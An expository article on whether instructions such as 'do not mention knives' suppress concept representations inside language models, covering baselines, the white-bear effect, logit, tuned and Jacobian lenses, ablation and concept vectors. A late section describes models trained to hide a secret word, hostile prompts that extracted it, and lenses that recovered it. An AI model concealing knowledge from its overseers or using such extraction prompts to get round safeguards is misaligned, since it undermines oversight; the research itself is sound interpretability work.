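# Whether instructions suppress internal concept representations in language models

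## What it means for an instruction to suppress a concept

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one short piece at a time, predicting each piece from everything before it. People steer these models mainly with written instructions, many of which are prohibitions, such as "avoid politics" or "do not reveal the password." An instruction has to name or describe what it forbids, so the model reads about the forbidden concept just before it has to leave it out. Since about 2025, several research groups have measured what then happens to the concept inside the network.

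Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, distinguish between the expression of a concept in a model's text and its representation inside the network. Their example is a model that must describe a kitchen without mentioning knives. If the model complies and writes about the stove and the sink, a search of the text for "knife" finds nothing, but the concept could still have been active in the network during writing. The text may even hint that it was, if the description lingers over cutting boards and chopping. Ramnauth and Scassellati think the distinction matters in practice because a concept that stays active may need only a small rewording of the prompt to reappear in the text, which would help explain why safeguards that consist only of instructions break so easily.

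### Tokens, layers and directions

To ask whether a concept is active, one needs to know where in the network to look. Language models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. In Anthropic's Claude models, for instance, "crookedly" is three tokens: "cr", "ook" and "edly". At each token position a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, keeps a vector of several thousand numbers, the residual stream. The network's layers act on this vector one after another. Each layer reads it, computes something and adds the result back in. If $E$ is the starting vector for a token, and $A_i$ and $M_i$ are what the two parts of layer $i$ add, then after $L$ layers the vector is

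$$h_{\text{final}} = E + \sum_{i=1}^{L} (A_i + M_i).$$

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of the Claude models, describes the residual stream at the first layer as holding little more than the identity of the current token. By the last layer, it holds a prediction of the next token. The layers in between compute whatever the model infers about the text. The unembedding matrix $W_U$, a fixed table of numbers, then turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores are converted into probabilities.

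A feed-forward network, which handles each position separately, produces $M_i$. Attention, the part of a layer that moves information from one position to another, produces $A_i$. At each position, attention assigns weights that sum to one across that position and the earlier ones, and brings in information from each in proportion to its weight. So while the model is writing "stove", attention can still bring in information from the word "knives" in an instruction thirty tokens back.

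Researchers usually assume that a concept such as *knife* corresponds to a direction in the space of possible activations, not to a single number in the residual stream. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) traces this idea's recent popularity partly to an early finding that the step from the word vector for "king" to the one for "queen" is roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman", as if one direction stood for gender. If $v$ is the direction for *knife* and $h$ is the residual stream at some position and layer, the dot product $h \cdot v$ gives a score for how much of the concept the activation carries. Any such measurement, whether it yields one score or a ranked list of words, is called a readout.

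The assumption holds for some concepts and fails for others. Lee and colleagues list exceptions: some models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and a search found no direction for relations between rarely paired words, such as a company and its chief executive. The result can also depend on which concept the researcher looks for. In a small network that had learned to play the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62–75% accuracy, but distinguished "my" stones from "your" stones with 99%. A low score for *knife* may therefore mean that the concept is inactive or that the researcher has picked a poor direction for it.

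A second difficulty, which affects every experiment on suppression, is that such scores have no natural zero. An activation's score of 0.08 for *knife* can be interpreted only by comparing it with the score under another prompt.

### The prompts that researchers compare

Studies of suppression vary the prompt and hold the task constant. Most of their prompts fall into seven kinds, which are reworded here for a kitchen setting.

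| Condition | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No mention | Describe a kitchen. | How far the task alone evokes the concept |
| Mention | My neighbour sells knives. Describe a kitchen. | The effect of the word's mere presence |
| Think | Think about knives while you describe a kitchen. | How active the concept becomes on request |
| Don't think | Whatever you do, do not think about knives. Describe a kitchen. | A ban on the thought |
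| Ignore | Knives are irrelevant to this task. Describe a kitchen. | A hint that the concept does not matter, with no ban |
| Do not mention | Describe a kitchen. Do not mention knives. | A ban on the word |
| Unrelated ban | Describe a kitchen. Do not mention flowers. | The effect of a prohibition as such |

Individual studies run only some of these conditions, which limits what they can show. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, put short questions to an open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with and without the sentence "Do not use the word X". In some cases the ban raised the probability of the banned word, but two conditions are not enough to tell whether this came from naming the word or from forbidding it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes a bare mention, and tries five to eight phrasings of each instruction so that its results do not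 depend on a single wording.

A condition's label can also be misleading. Ramnauth and Scassellati call one of their conditions "direct mention", but its wording is "Include white bear in the description". This is a request for the concept, so the condition is closer to "think" than to a mention without a request.

An instruction not to use a word restricts only the model's output, so anyone can check compliance by reading the answer. The model could comply perfectly with the concept fully active, and it might even need the concept active to avoid the word. An instruction not to think about a concept applies to the model's internal activity, so an answer that never mentions the concept is no evidence of compliance. Only a readout of that activity can show whether the model complied, and the measurement doesn't depend on whether language models have "thoughts" in any richer sense.

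Negation inside a statement also differs from an instruction to suppress a concept. "The gas is not dangerous" makes a claim about the gas, while "Do not mention danger" restricts what the model may write. *How Language Models Process Negation* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied negated statements, using prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in the open models Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. It found that the models both suppress representations related to the negated concept and build a representation of what remains, so that "not gas" becomes something close to "solid" or "liquid", and that the building matters more. A related study, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026), found that the parts of the model that support the original answer in the plain sentence attend less to that answer once the sentence contains a negation.

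A statement that something is not a gas suggests an alternative the model can predict, such as a liquid, but an instruction to describe a kitchen without mentioning knives suggests no particular replacement. How well a model handles "not" is therefore weak evidence about what it does with a forbidden concept, and researchers have to test instructions to avoid a concept separately.

### Suppressed compared with what

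An instruction suppresses a concept if it makes the concept less active in the model than it would be under a baseline prompt. The baseline could be a prompt that asks the model to think about the concept, one that only mentions it, or one that doesn't mention it at all.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose a readout detects *knife* in 2% of trials when the prompt doesn't mention it, 60% when the prompt only mentions it, 70% when the instruction is to "think" about it, 58% when it is "don't think" about it, and 25% when it is to "ignore" it.

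| Baseline (invented rates) | Don't think: 58% | Ignore: 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Think: 70% | 12 points lower | 45 points lower |
| Mention: 60% | 2 points lower | 35 points lower |
| No mention: 2% | 56 points higher | 23 points higher |

Whether a model appears to suppress a concept on request depends on which conditions are compared. The rate is 12 points lower under "don't think" than under "think", but 10 of those points come from "think" raising the rate above the mention condition and only 2 from "don't think" lowering it. Those 2 points might well be noise, since each condition would need roughly 4,600 independent trials before a gap of that size cleared the usual 95% margin. Compared with the no-mention baseline alone, "don't think" appears to backfire badly. "Ignore" removes more than half of the increase caused by the mention, but it still leaves *knife* far more active than if it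 had not been mentioned.

Each baseline is useful for a different question. The comparison with "think" shows that the model responds differently to the two instructions, but not which instruction caused the difference. The comparison with a mention is closest to the ordinary sense of "suppress", because both prompts contain the word and only one tells the model to avoid it. The comparison with no mention matters most to someone writing a prompt, who could leave knives out of it entirely.

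The no-mention baseline also depends on the task. In the copying task, a common test in which the model writes out a fixed, unrelated sentence, the concept hardly ever appears unless the prompt mentions it. Because the baseline rate is already near zero, no instruction could suppress the concept in this strictest sense. Other prompts have a higher baseline. A prompt about a kitchen can evoke knives without naming them, and a question about the capital of France, one of Rana's examples, makes "Paris" the natural answer before any ban is added, so an instruction has room to lower the rate. A finding that bans leave a concept above its no-mention level in one task therefore may not hold in another.

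Published definitions of backfiring differ in just this way. Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models the instruction "do not mention X", followed by up to 1,024 tokens of distracting text, and measured the probability of the forbidden word. They use two baselines. One is a neutral prompt of the same length without the ban:

$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(X \mid \text{neutral}) - \log p(X \mid \text{ban})\big].$$

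A negative $S$ means that the ban made the word more likely than it was without the ban. The second measure uses a different baseline, the average for banned prompts with the longest distractors, assuming that the ban has worn off by then. A positive result on this measure means that the word is more likely soon after the ban than long after it, which could happen even if the ban lowered the word's probability at both points. Both measures use the probability at the model's output, so they are only indirect evidence of how active the concept is in earlier layers.

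### The word in the prompt

The largest confound in these comparisons is that the instruction names the concept it bans. "Do not mention knives" puts the token "knives" into the prompt. At that position the residual stream begins as little more than the identity of the token, so a readout there will find *knife* regardless of the rest of the sentence, just as it would in "I sold my knives". A high score at the prompt's own tokens therefore mostly reflects which words the prompt contains.

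It therefore matters where researchers measure activations. Some average them over every position, including those of the forbidden word. Some read only the last token, and others read the tokens of the concept's name, where the problem is worst. Ramnauth and Scassellati try all three in an experiment that compares five prompt conditions.

Measuring the concept's representation at the tokens the model writes is the cleaner choice. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* both do this with the copying task, in which the model copies a sentence unrelated to the concept. Because the sentence is the same under every instruction, any difference in the measurements has to come from the prompt.

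Even this does not rule out the influence of the word in the prompt, because attention gives each written token a path back to the instruction. Rana measured the attention along that path at the point where the answer begins. On questions where the model strongly favoured the banned word, about 1% of the attention went to that word in the instruction and about 21% to the question. That 1% is small, but it is an average over many attention units, some of which may attend to the word far more than others. Rana also warns that attention weights show where information can flow, not what the network does with it. A concept may therefore be active at a written token only because the word appeared in the prompt, and not because the prompt prohibited it.

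The mention condition controls for the word's presence in the prompt. It contains the same word as the ban, and later tokens have the same path back to it, so subtracting its score from the score under the ban leaves the effect of the ban. The unrelated ban shows how a prohibition changes the readings when the prompt does not contain the word, so it captures any general effect of telling a model to avoid something.

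Ramnauth and Scassellati include an indirect ban as a further control: "Do not mention or allude to a large white mammal living in arctic regions." The prompt no longer contains "white bear", so repetition of the name cannot explain any remaining activation of the concept. But a model that understands the description will activate the concept even without a ban. Separating the effect of the ban from that of the description would require a prompt with the same description and no ban, which their five conditions do not include.

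### The white bear

The suspicion that banning a thought backfires comes from psychology. In *Paradoxical Effects of Thought Suppression* (1987), Wegner, Schneider and colleagues had 34 students speak their thoughts aloud, alone, in five-minute periods, and ring a bell whenever a white bear came to mind. Half the students first tried not to think of the bear and then tried to think of it, and the other half did the reverse. Bell rings and spoken mentions averaged 6.78 while the students were trying to avoid the thought and 19.22 while they were trying to have it. Suppression worked in part, but the bear still came to mind more than once a minute. When asked to think of the bear, students who had suppressed the thought first had it more often than students who started by thinking of it. Wegner's *Ironic processes of mental control* (1994) explains such failures with two processes. An operating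 process searches for other things to think about, which takes effort, while a monitoring process checks for the forbidden thought with very little effort. When a person is tired, rushed or busy, the operating process weakens but the monitoring continues, and the monitoring itself makes the person more sensitive to the thought.

The 1987 experiment had no group that never heard of the bear, so it has no equivalent of the no-mention baseline. Most later studies also compared people suppressing a thought with people trying to think it. Wang, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2020), in *Ironic Effects of Thought Suppression*, pooled 31 such studies. Without a competing mental task, people who suppressed a thought had it less than people who concentrated on it, by 1.38 standard deviations. With a competing task, such as holding a string of digits in memory, they had it more, by 0.34. The rebound after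 suppression was small, at 0.19, and was indistinguishable from zero after one correction for small-study bias. These results don't support the popular claim that trying not to think of something always makes people think of it more.

For language models the idea yields two predictions. The strong one is that a concept is more active when the prompt bans it than when the prompt merely mentions it. The weak one is that the concept is more active under a ban than with no mention at all. Writing $a$ for how active the concept is:

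$$\text{strong: } a_{\text{ban}} > a_{\text{mention}} \qquad\qquad \text{weak: } a_{\text{ban}} > a_{\text{no mention}}$$

In the invented example, "don't think" satisfies the weak prediction by 56 points and misses the strong one by 2. Ramnauth and Scassellati state the strong prediction as the same inequality, but their mention condition tells the model to include the concept. This makes the prediction harder to satisfy, and a ban that fails it might still exceed a bare mention.

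The weak prediction, that a concept is more active under a ban than with no mention, is the easier one to satisfy, but satisfying it doesn't establish an ironic effect. A sentence about a neighbour who sells knives would probably also leave *knife* more active than no mention would. Ramnauth and Scassellati suggest that a model under a ban may have to keep the concept active to check its own text against the rule, much as Wegner's monitoring process does. A simpler explanation is that the word in the prompt primes the network and the "do not" in front of it changes little. Both explanations predict the weak effect, but they differ on how a ban compares with a mere mention. Priming alone would leave the concept about equally active in both conditions, while a monitor that added activity of its own would make it more active under the ban.

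## Reading a layer as a ranked list of words

Comparing a ban on a concept with a bare mention of it requires a readout that works at the tokens the model writes. Lenses are one family of such readouts, and they convert the residual stream at a chosen layer into a ranked list of words. If "knife" ranks near the top while the model writes about the stove, the concept is probably active at that point. Researchers mainly use three lenses, which all end by multiplying by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ but differ in what they do to the activation first.

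### From an activation to a list

A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist, published the logit lens in 2020. It takes the residual-stream vector $h$ at one layer and one token position and treats it as if it came from the last layer:

$$\text{logit lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(h)\big).$$

Here norm is the rescaling the model already applies to its final vector, and softmax converts the scores from $W_U$, called logits, into probabilities without changing their order. Sorting the tokens by probability gives the ranked list. The logit lens needs no training, and its list shows what the model would predict if it skipped its remaining layers.

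Reading a layer as a ranked list of words works only if a word has the same direction in the middle of the network as at the end. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) explains that only the last layers have to match $W_U$, so earlier layers can store a concept along whatever direction suits the computation that follows. Belrose and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens gave unreliable lists in early layers and failed entirely on some models, such as BLOOM and OPT.

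Belrose and colleagues proposed the tuned lens as a remedy. It gives each layer its own trained matrix $T$ and offset $b$, which translate the activation into the last layer's format:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(T h + b)\big).$$

Training adjusts $T$ and $b$ to bring the resulting probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction. In their interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that the tuned lens therefore estimates what the model will output next, which may differ from what the model is computing at that layer.

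Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of slopes. In this case, it records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when someone nudges each number in the residual stream at layer $\ell$. Attention carries information forward, so a nudge at position $t$ can change the final vector at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. The J-lens averages these slopes over positions, later positions and prompts:

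$$J_\ell = \text{average over prompts, } t \text{ and } t' \ge t \text{ of } \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

Gurnee and colleagues computed the average across a thousand passages of ordinary text, each 128 tokens long. This gives one fixed matrix $J_\ell$ per layer, which can be applied to any activation from that layer. The logit lens is the special case in which $J_\ell$ leaves the activation unchanged.

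The slopes from a single prompt reflect both an activation's general tendency and its particular role in that prompt. The J-lens averages the slopes over many prompts, so its list shows which words the activation tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. A word can therefore rank first in the list at a moment when the model has no chance of producing it.

A toy case in two dimensions, without the normalization, shows how far the matrix can change the list. Suppose the vocabulary has two words, with the unembedding directions "orange" $= (1, 0)$ and "knife" $= (0, 1)$, and the activation is $h = (1, 2)$. The logit lens gives "orange" a score of 1 and "knife" a score of 2, so "knife" ranks first with a probability of 73%. Now suppose the remaining layers swap the two coordinates on the way to the output:

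$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J h = (2, 1).$$

The J-lens gives "orange" a score of 2 and "knife" a score of 1, so "orange" ranks first with the same 73%. A researcher who used the logit lens here would report a strong knife representation, even though the model was more likely to output "orange".

### Ranking, scoring and decomposing

Each word also has a J-lens direction at layer $\ell$, which is its row in the matrix $W_U J_\ell$. In the toy case, this direction is $(0, 1)$ for "orange" and $(1, 0)$ for "knife", swapped from their unembedding directions. Researchers use J-lens directions to read activations in three ways.

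Researchers can rank the whole vocabulary at a layer without guessing what the model might be representing. But a word's rank also depends on the scores of other words. "Knife" can fall from first to twentieth place with no change in its own score if nineteen other words become more active. This can mislead a study of suppression, because an instruction such as "don't think about knives" may well evoke other concepts, including the concept of thinking.

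Scoring one chosen word avoids this problem. The score is either the dot product of the activation with the word's J-lens direction or their cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the two vectors. For $h = (1, 2)$, the cosine similarity is 0.89 with "orange" and 0.45 with "knife". But the researcher has to know which word to look for.

Decomposition finds a few words whose J-lens directions can be combined to rebuild the activation. Suppose the toy vocabulary also contains "blade", with the direction $(0.8, 0.6)$, and the activation is $(2, 0)$. The scores are 2 for "knife", 1.6 for "blade" and 0 for "orange". A ranking makes "blade" look nearly as active as "knife" only because their directions are similar. The activation is exactly twice the "knife" direction, so a decomposition returns "knife" alone.

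In a real model, the vocabulary is larger than the number of dimensions, and there are endless ways to write an activation as a sum of word directions. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a small number of words, typically no more than 25, and only weights of zero or more. The J-space is the set of all activations that can be written exactly in this way:

$$h = \sum_{w \in S} c_w v_w, \qquad c_w \ge 0, \quad |S| \le k,$$

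where $v_w$ is the J-lens direction for word $w$, $S$ is the chosen set of words and $k$ is the limit on their number. With $k = 1$, the toy J-space consists of three rays, one for each word. The activation $(2, 0)$ lies on one of them, while $(1, 2)$ lies on none and needs two words.

Most activations lie outside the J-space, so researchers find the nearest point inside it, called the activation's J-space component. This component accounts for at most 10% of the variance in the Claude models' activations. Even a concept vector, a direction that researchers build for a single concept by another method, has a median of only 6–7% of its variance in the J-space. J-lens and concept-vector readings for the same concept therefore measure largely different things, and an instruction could lower one without lowering the other.

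### Removing a concept and swapping it for another

A ranked list shows what an activation contains, but the model may not use that information. To test whether it does, researchers change the activation partway through the network, run the remaining layers and see whether the output changes.

Ablation removes one concept. If $d$ is the word's J-lens direction scaled to length one, the edit subtracts the part of the activation that lies along it:

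$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot d)\, d.$$

*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, a 2026 study of a different network design, gives the same formula. It also gives the opposite operation, injection, which adds a multiple of $d$. In the toy case, ablating "orange" turns $(1, 2)$ into $(1, 0)$, and the model's leaning towards "orange" drops from 2 to 0. Ablating along the logit-lens direction for "orange" would give $(0, 2)$, which leaves "orange" at 2 and removes "knife" instead.

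A swap exchanges two concepts and leaves everything else in place. The researcher expresses the relevant part of the activation as an amount of one word's direction plus an amount of the other's, and then trades the amounts. In the toy case, $h$ contains 2 units of "orange" and 1 of "knife". After the swap it contains 1 of "orange" and 2 of "knife", which makes it $(2, 1)$. With $V$ as the matrix whose columns are the two directions, $V^{\dagger}$ as its pseudoinverse and $\sigma$ as the exchange of two numbers, the general rule is

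$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h \leftarrow h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

The pseudoinverse corrects for any overlap between the two directions.

Gurnee and colleagues used swaps to show that Claude models reason with concepts they never write down. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to work out that the animal is a spider. "Spider" appeared in the J-lens at intermediate layers, though neither the prompt nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 such two-step questions, the swap produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

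Swapping the intermediate concept ("spider") took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer ("8"). This favours the view that the model first identifies the animal and then determines how many legs it has. If the "spider" swap instead changed the answer directly, because the "spider" direction contains some of the "8" direction, both swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

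The J-space component seems to account for most of a concept vector's effect on the model's answer, despite its small size. In one experiment, the model had to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. When researchers swapped one item for another along the J-space component of the concept vectors, the new item entered the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping along the rest of the vectors, which held about 93% of the variance, had this effect in only 5% of trials at the same strength.

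A word can also appear in the J-lens without affecting the task. In the same study, Sonnet 4.5 was given passages in Spanish and other languages, and the name of the language appeared in the readouts during every task. Swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed the model's answer when it was asked to name the passage's language or a famous author in that language. When asked to continue the passage, the model still wrote fluent Spanish after the swap. A forbidden concept that appears in a readout may likewise have little or no effect on the text.

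Failed edits are harder to interpret. Swaps failed most often where the original concept was only weakly present in the activation. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts J-lenses for 36 open models, warns that swaps in small models easily overshoot unless the user limits them to a few layers. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, reviewed the work publicly at Anthropic's request in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026). He expects ablation to remove only a fraction of a concept, because a J-lens direction only approximates the one the model uses. A behaviour may therefore survive ablation because enough of the concept remains to produce it.

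### How the lenses compare

To compare the lenses, Gurnee and colleagues built six sets of prompts in which the model must compute a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. The sets cover two-step facts, multilingual questions, order of operations in arithmetic, rhymes planned ahead in poetry, typos and associations. The researchers knew each prompt's hidden concept in advance, so they could check whether each lens listed it.

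They read each prompt at one token position and counted the concept as recovered at $k$ if it was among the top $k$ words at any layer. They then combined the results for many values of $k$ into one score, which reaches 1 if a lens always ranks the concept first. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was modest for two-step facts and associations and large for the other four. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost nothing on associations and poetry.

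An online tutorial, *The Jacobian lens*, reports scores on the same six sets for a small Qwen model.

| Prompt set | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Typos | 0.781 | 0.432 |
| Order of operations | 0.638 | 0.242 |
| Two-step facts | 0.530 | 0.262 |
| Multilingual | 0.484 | 0.265 |
| Associations | 0.053 | 0.003 |
| Poetry | 0.039 | 0.031 |

The J-lens does better in every row here too, but both lenses score close to zero in the last two. Either the small model does not compute these concepts or neither lens detects them, and the scores are not enough to tell which.

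The tuned lens did poorly because it was trained to predict the next token. On a prompt that required identifying Mars to reach the answer "red", the J-lens listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" as the layers progressed. The logit lens listed fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the earlier layers, then "Mars" and "red" in the later ones. The tuned lens listed "red" from a little over a third of the way through the network and mostly missed the intermediate step. On associations and poetry, the token after the position being read was only a full stop or a line break, so a lens trained to predict that token was unlikely to list anything else.

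The tuned lens is a poor choice for studying bans because it is trained to match the model's final prediction. A model that follows the instruction "do not mention knives" gives "knife" a low probability in that prediction, so the lens will tend to rank "knife" low whether or not the concept is active in the middle layers.

The J-lens had a clearer lead in the tests of causal effect. For two-step facts, ablating the hidden concept along its J-lens direction changed the model's output probabilities about twice as much as ablating it along the logit-lens or tuned-lens direction. Swaps along J-lens directions also changed the answer substantially more often on all three sizes of Claude model. The tuned lens was best at predicting the next token and the J-lens was worst, but this matters little because the J-lens is meant to find concepts the model is not about to say.

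The logit lens is still useful because it needs no setup and, according to Gurnee and colleagues, captures much of the same structure in later layers, though less reliably. A newsletter post, *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, recounts the neuroscientist Erik Hoel's objection that, given this overlap, the Jacobian step adds too little to name the whole idea after it. His objection is reasonable for reading two-step facts in late layers, but weaker for ablation and swaps, where the choice of direction made a large difference.

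The J-lens also takes fairly little text to compute. Its recovery scores were higher than those of the other two lenses with as few as ten passages in the average, and adding the remaining 990 improved them only modestly.

### Why an average of slopes yields words

The J-lens worked before anyone had a detailed theory of why, and two later papers offer different explanations. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, interpret the readout as a forecast. Let $y$ be the average of the model's final vectors at the current and later positions. A statistician who wanted to predict $y$ from the activation $h$ with a straight-line formula would use the least-squares slope

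$$W^{*} = \text{Cov}(y, h)\,\text{Cov}(h)^{-1}.$$

A theorem by Charles Stein shows that if $h$ is Gaussian, the average of the local slopes equals $W^{*}$. On this account, the J-lens list approximates the best linear guess at what the model will say.

The equality depends on activations following a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution). For example, if $h$ is a single number and $y = h^3$, the local slope is $3h^2$. When $h$ is Gaussian with variance 1, the average local slope and the least-squares slope are both 3. When $h$ follows a Laplace distribution with scale 1, which produces extreme values more often, the average local slope is 6 and the least-squares slope is 12. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) object to the forecast account because transformer activations are far from Gaussian, with a few values orders of magnitude larger than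 the rest. Yan and colleagues acknowledge the resulting error and find that it shrinks towards the last layers, so their account is most accurate where the lenses differ least.

They also asked which pairs of positions contribute most to the average. A small share of pairs dominates, and these fall into two groups. In the first, the later position is the same as the current one or close to it, so the slopes mostly concern the next few tokens. The second consists of pairs involving a few special positions that influence many later ones or are influenced by many earlier ones. The paper's title refers to these groups as short horizons and sparse concepts.

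If the remaining pairs only add noise, leaving them out should improve the lens. On the open model Qwen3-8B, Yan and colleagues counted the combinations of layer and position at which a hidden concept reached the top ten. Averaged over the six prompt sets, the count rose from 18.7 with the ordinary J-lens to 22.1 with only the strongest 20% of pairs, though it fell slightly for two-step facts. Keeping only the strongest 1% lowered the average to 16.5. The attempt to separate the two groups failed because removing the effect of each position on itself weakened next-token prediction, as expected, but also cut the concept count to 15.0. The J-lens seems to find hidden concepts partly through the same slopes that predict the next token.

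Ostrow and colleagues start from a different observation: the average of many Jacobians need not resemble any one of them. They ask which directions survive the averaging. For a direction $v$ of length one,

$$\lVert J v \rVert = a(v) \times \rho_{\tau}(v) \times \rho_{c}(v).$$

The first factor, $a$, is the average size of the effect on the final layer of a nudge along $v$. The other two lie between 0 and 1. $\rho_{\tau}$ measures how consistent the effect is across later tokens, and $\rho_c$ measures how consistent it is across contexts. If a nudge raises "knife" in half of all contexts and lowers it equally in the other half, then $\rho_c$ is zero and the direction vanishes from the lens, however strong its effect in each case. In several open models, the leading J-lens directions scored higher on all three factors than random directions did. A document's topic, for example, should survive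 the averaging, while a word's part of speech changes too quickly to do so.

The J-lens matrix is an average over ordinary text, in which few passages forbid a word. If an activation usually leads to "knife", the J-lens will list "knife" even when the prompt bans the word and later layers use the activation to keep it out of the answer. The list alone therefore doesn't show whether the activation makes the model more likely to say the word or helps the model avoid it. The J-lens could also miss a forbidden concept if the model stored it in a special form used only under bans, because the average would contain little trace of that form.

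Nanda offers a more intuitive reason why slopes work better than a fitted prediction. A regression estimates what the final layer usually contains when the model represents basketball, including everything the model tends to infer from basketball later on. A slope measures what would change if the model represented basketball very slightly more strongly. That change is too small to cause further inference, so the result stays closer to what the activation contains now. This argument is hard to reconcile with the forecast account, since the regression and the average slope are identical in the Gaussian case. The tuned lens's poor results seem to support Nanda, but they are not conclusive, because the tuned lens predicts only the next token and the forecast in Yan and colleagues also covers later ones.

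### Attempts to reproduce the results

For the review, Nanda and two junior researchers built their own J-lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B from 25 passages. They replicated the results on multilingual questions and typos, both for reading concepts and for swapping them. They did not replicate the results on poetry and arithmetic, which Nanda attributes to possible mistakes in the replication or to a weaker model. With two-step facts, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, the opposite of what one would expect if the model needed the intermediate concept first. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related.

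The review is nonetheless favourable. Nanda accepts that models have a working memory for intermediate concepts and that the J-lens gives partial access to it, but expects the lens to miss some concepts and to list others that are not there. Nanda recommends using it to suggest hypotheses, which other methods then have to confirm. A separate attempt to replicate the findings on the much older GPT-2 reportedly failed.

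### A hidden word known in advance

In most experiments, researchers have no independent way to know whether a concept is active, so they can't check a lens's output. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, built models for which the answer is known. They trained 20 copies of the open model Gemma 2 9B to play a version of the party game Taboo, in which each copy gives hints about one secret word without ever saying it. The word did not appear in the training conversations, so each model had to infer it from the hints it learned to give. The word was also absent from the prompts, so a lens that finds it cannot be picking it up from there.

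Asking the models directly for their secret word never worked, and ten hostile prompts written by another model extracted it at least once in 17.5% of cases. The researchers then applied the logit lens at layer 32 while the models wrote hints, averaged each token's probability over the whole reply and excluded any word the model had written. The secret word ranked first in 16.5% of replies and in the top five in 35%. Over ten replies, it reached the top five at least once for 75% of the models.

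These rates are far above chance, since the vocabulary contains many thousands of tokens, and they show that a lens can find a concept that a model has learned not to express. They may slightly overstate how well the method works, because the researchers chose layer 32 after seeing that the secret word often appeared there. The word was still missing from the top five in about two thirds of replies, although the models were giving hints about it throughout. Averaging over the reply may explain some of these misses, since the word's probability tended to peak at a few tokens, such as "a" and "the", and was low elsewhere.

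A second language model that saw only the hints guessed the secret word from 54.5% of replies, more often than the lens found it.

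## Measuring one chosen concept with a direction or a probe

A researcher who has told a model not to think about bread already knows which concept to look for, so they don't need a lens's ranking of the whole vocabulary. It is simpler to record the model's activations when bread is the topic and measure how closely other activations resemble them. Researchers do this with either a concept vector, which is a difference between average activations, or a linear probe, which is a small classifier trained on labelled examples. Both methods give each activation one score, and the concept doesn't have to match a single token because neither method uses the unembedding matrix.

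### Building a concept vector

The usual recipe comes from *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. The researcher gives the model the prompt "Tell me about bread." and records the residual stream at the last token before the reply, which in that study is the colon after "Assistant". By then the model has read the whole request and written none of the answer. The colon is also the same for every concept, so the identity of the current token cancels out in the next step, which is to repeat the procedure with many other words and subtract their average:

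$$v_{\text{bread}} = h_{\text{bread}} - \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{w \in B} h_w.$$

Here $h_w$ is the activation for the word $w$, and $B$ is the set of baseline words. Each layer has its own vector. *Measuring Activation Control in Large Language Models* (Kowalski, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses this recipe in a benchmark of 25 open models, with 99 baseline words such as "desks", "bacon" and "justice". The activations for such varied words mostly share the information that the model is about to answer a question about something, and the subtraction removes this shared part.

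Only a handful of the 99 words are foods, so after the subtraction the bread vector still contains much of what distinguishes food in general from desks and justice. It may also contain some of the model's preparation for the opening words of its reply, which are likely to name bread. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* acknowledges that its vectors may carry meanings other than the intended one.

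To check whether a vector carries its concept, researchers can add it to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation and see what the model writes. When the researchers did this to Claude Opus 4.1 with the vector for "ocean", the model replied that it detected no injected thought, then added that the ocean was calm. The vector evidently carries the concept. The negative of a concept vector is harder to interpret. When the researchers injected negative vectors, the models named words with no discernible pattern, including "mirror" and "Pennsylvania". A score below zero for bread therefore doesn't indicate that the model represents "not bread".

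The recipe also works better on some models than on others. In an informal test on Gemma 3 27B, vectors built this way were poor at distinguishing passages about a concept from unrelated passages, and vectors recorded at the concept word itself did better.

### Cosine similarity and projection

To score an activation $h$ against the concept vector $v$, researchers use either the cosine similarity or the raw projection:

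$$\cos(h, v) = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert h \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}, \qquad \text{projection} = \frac{h \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert} = \lVert h \rVert \cos(h, v).$$

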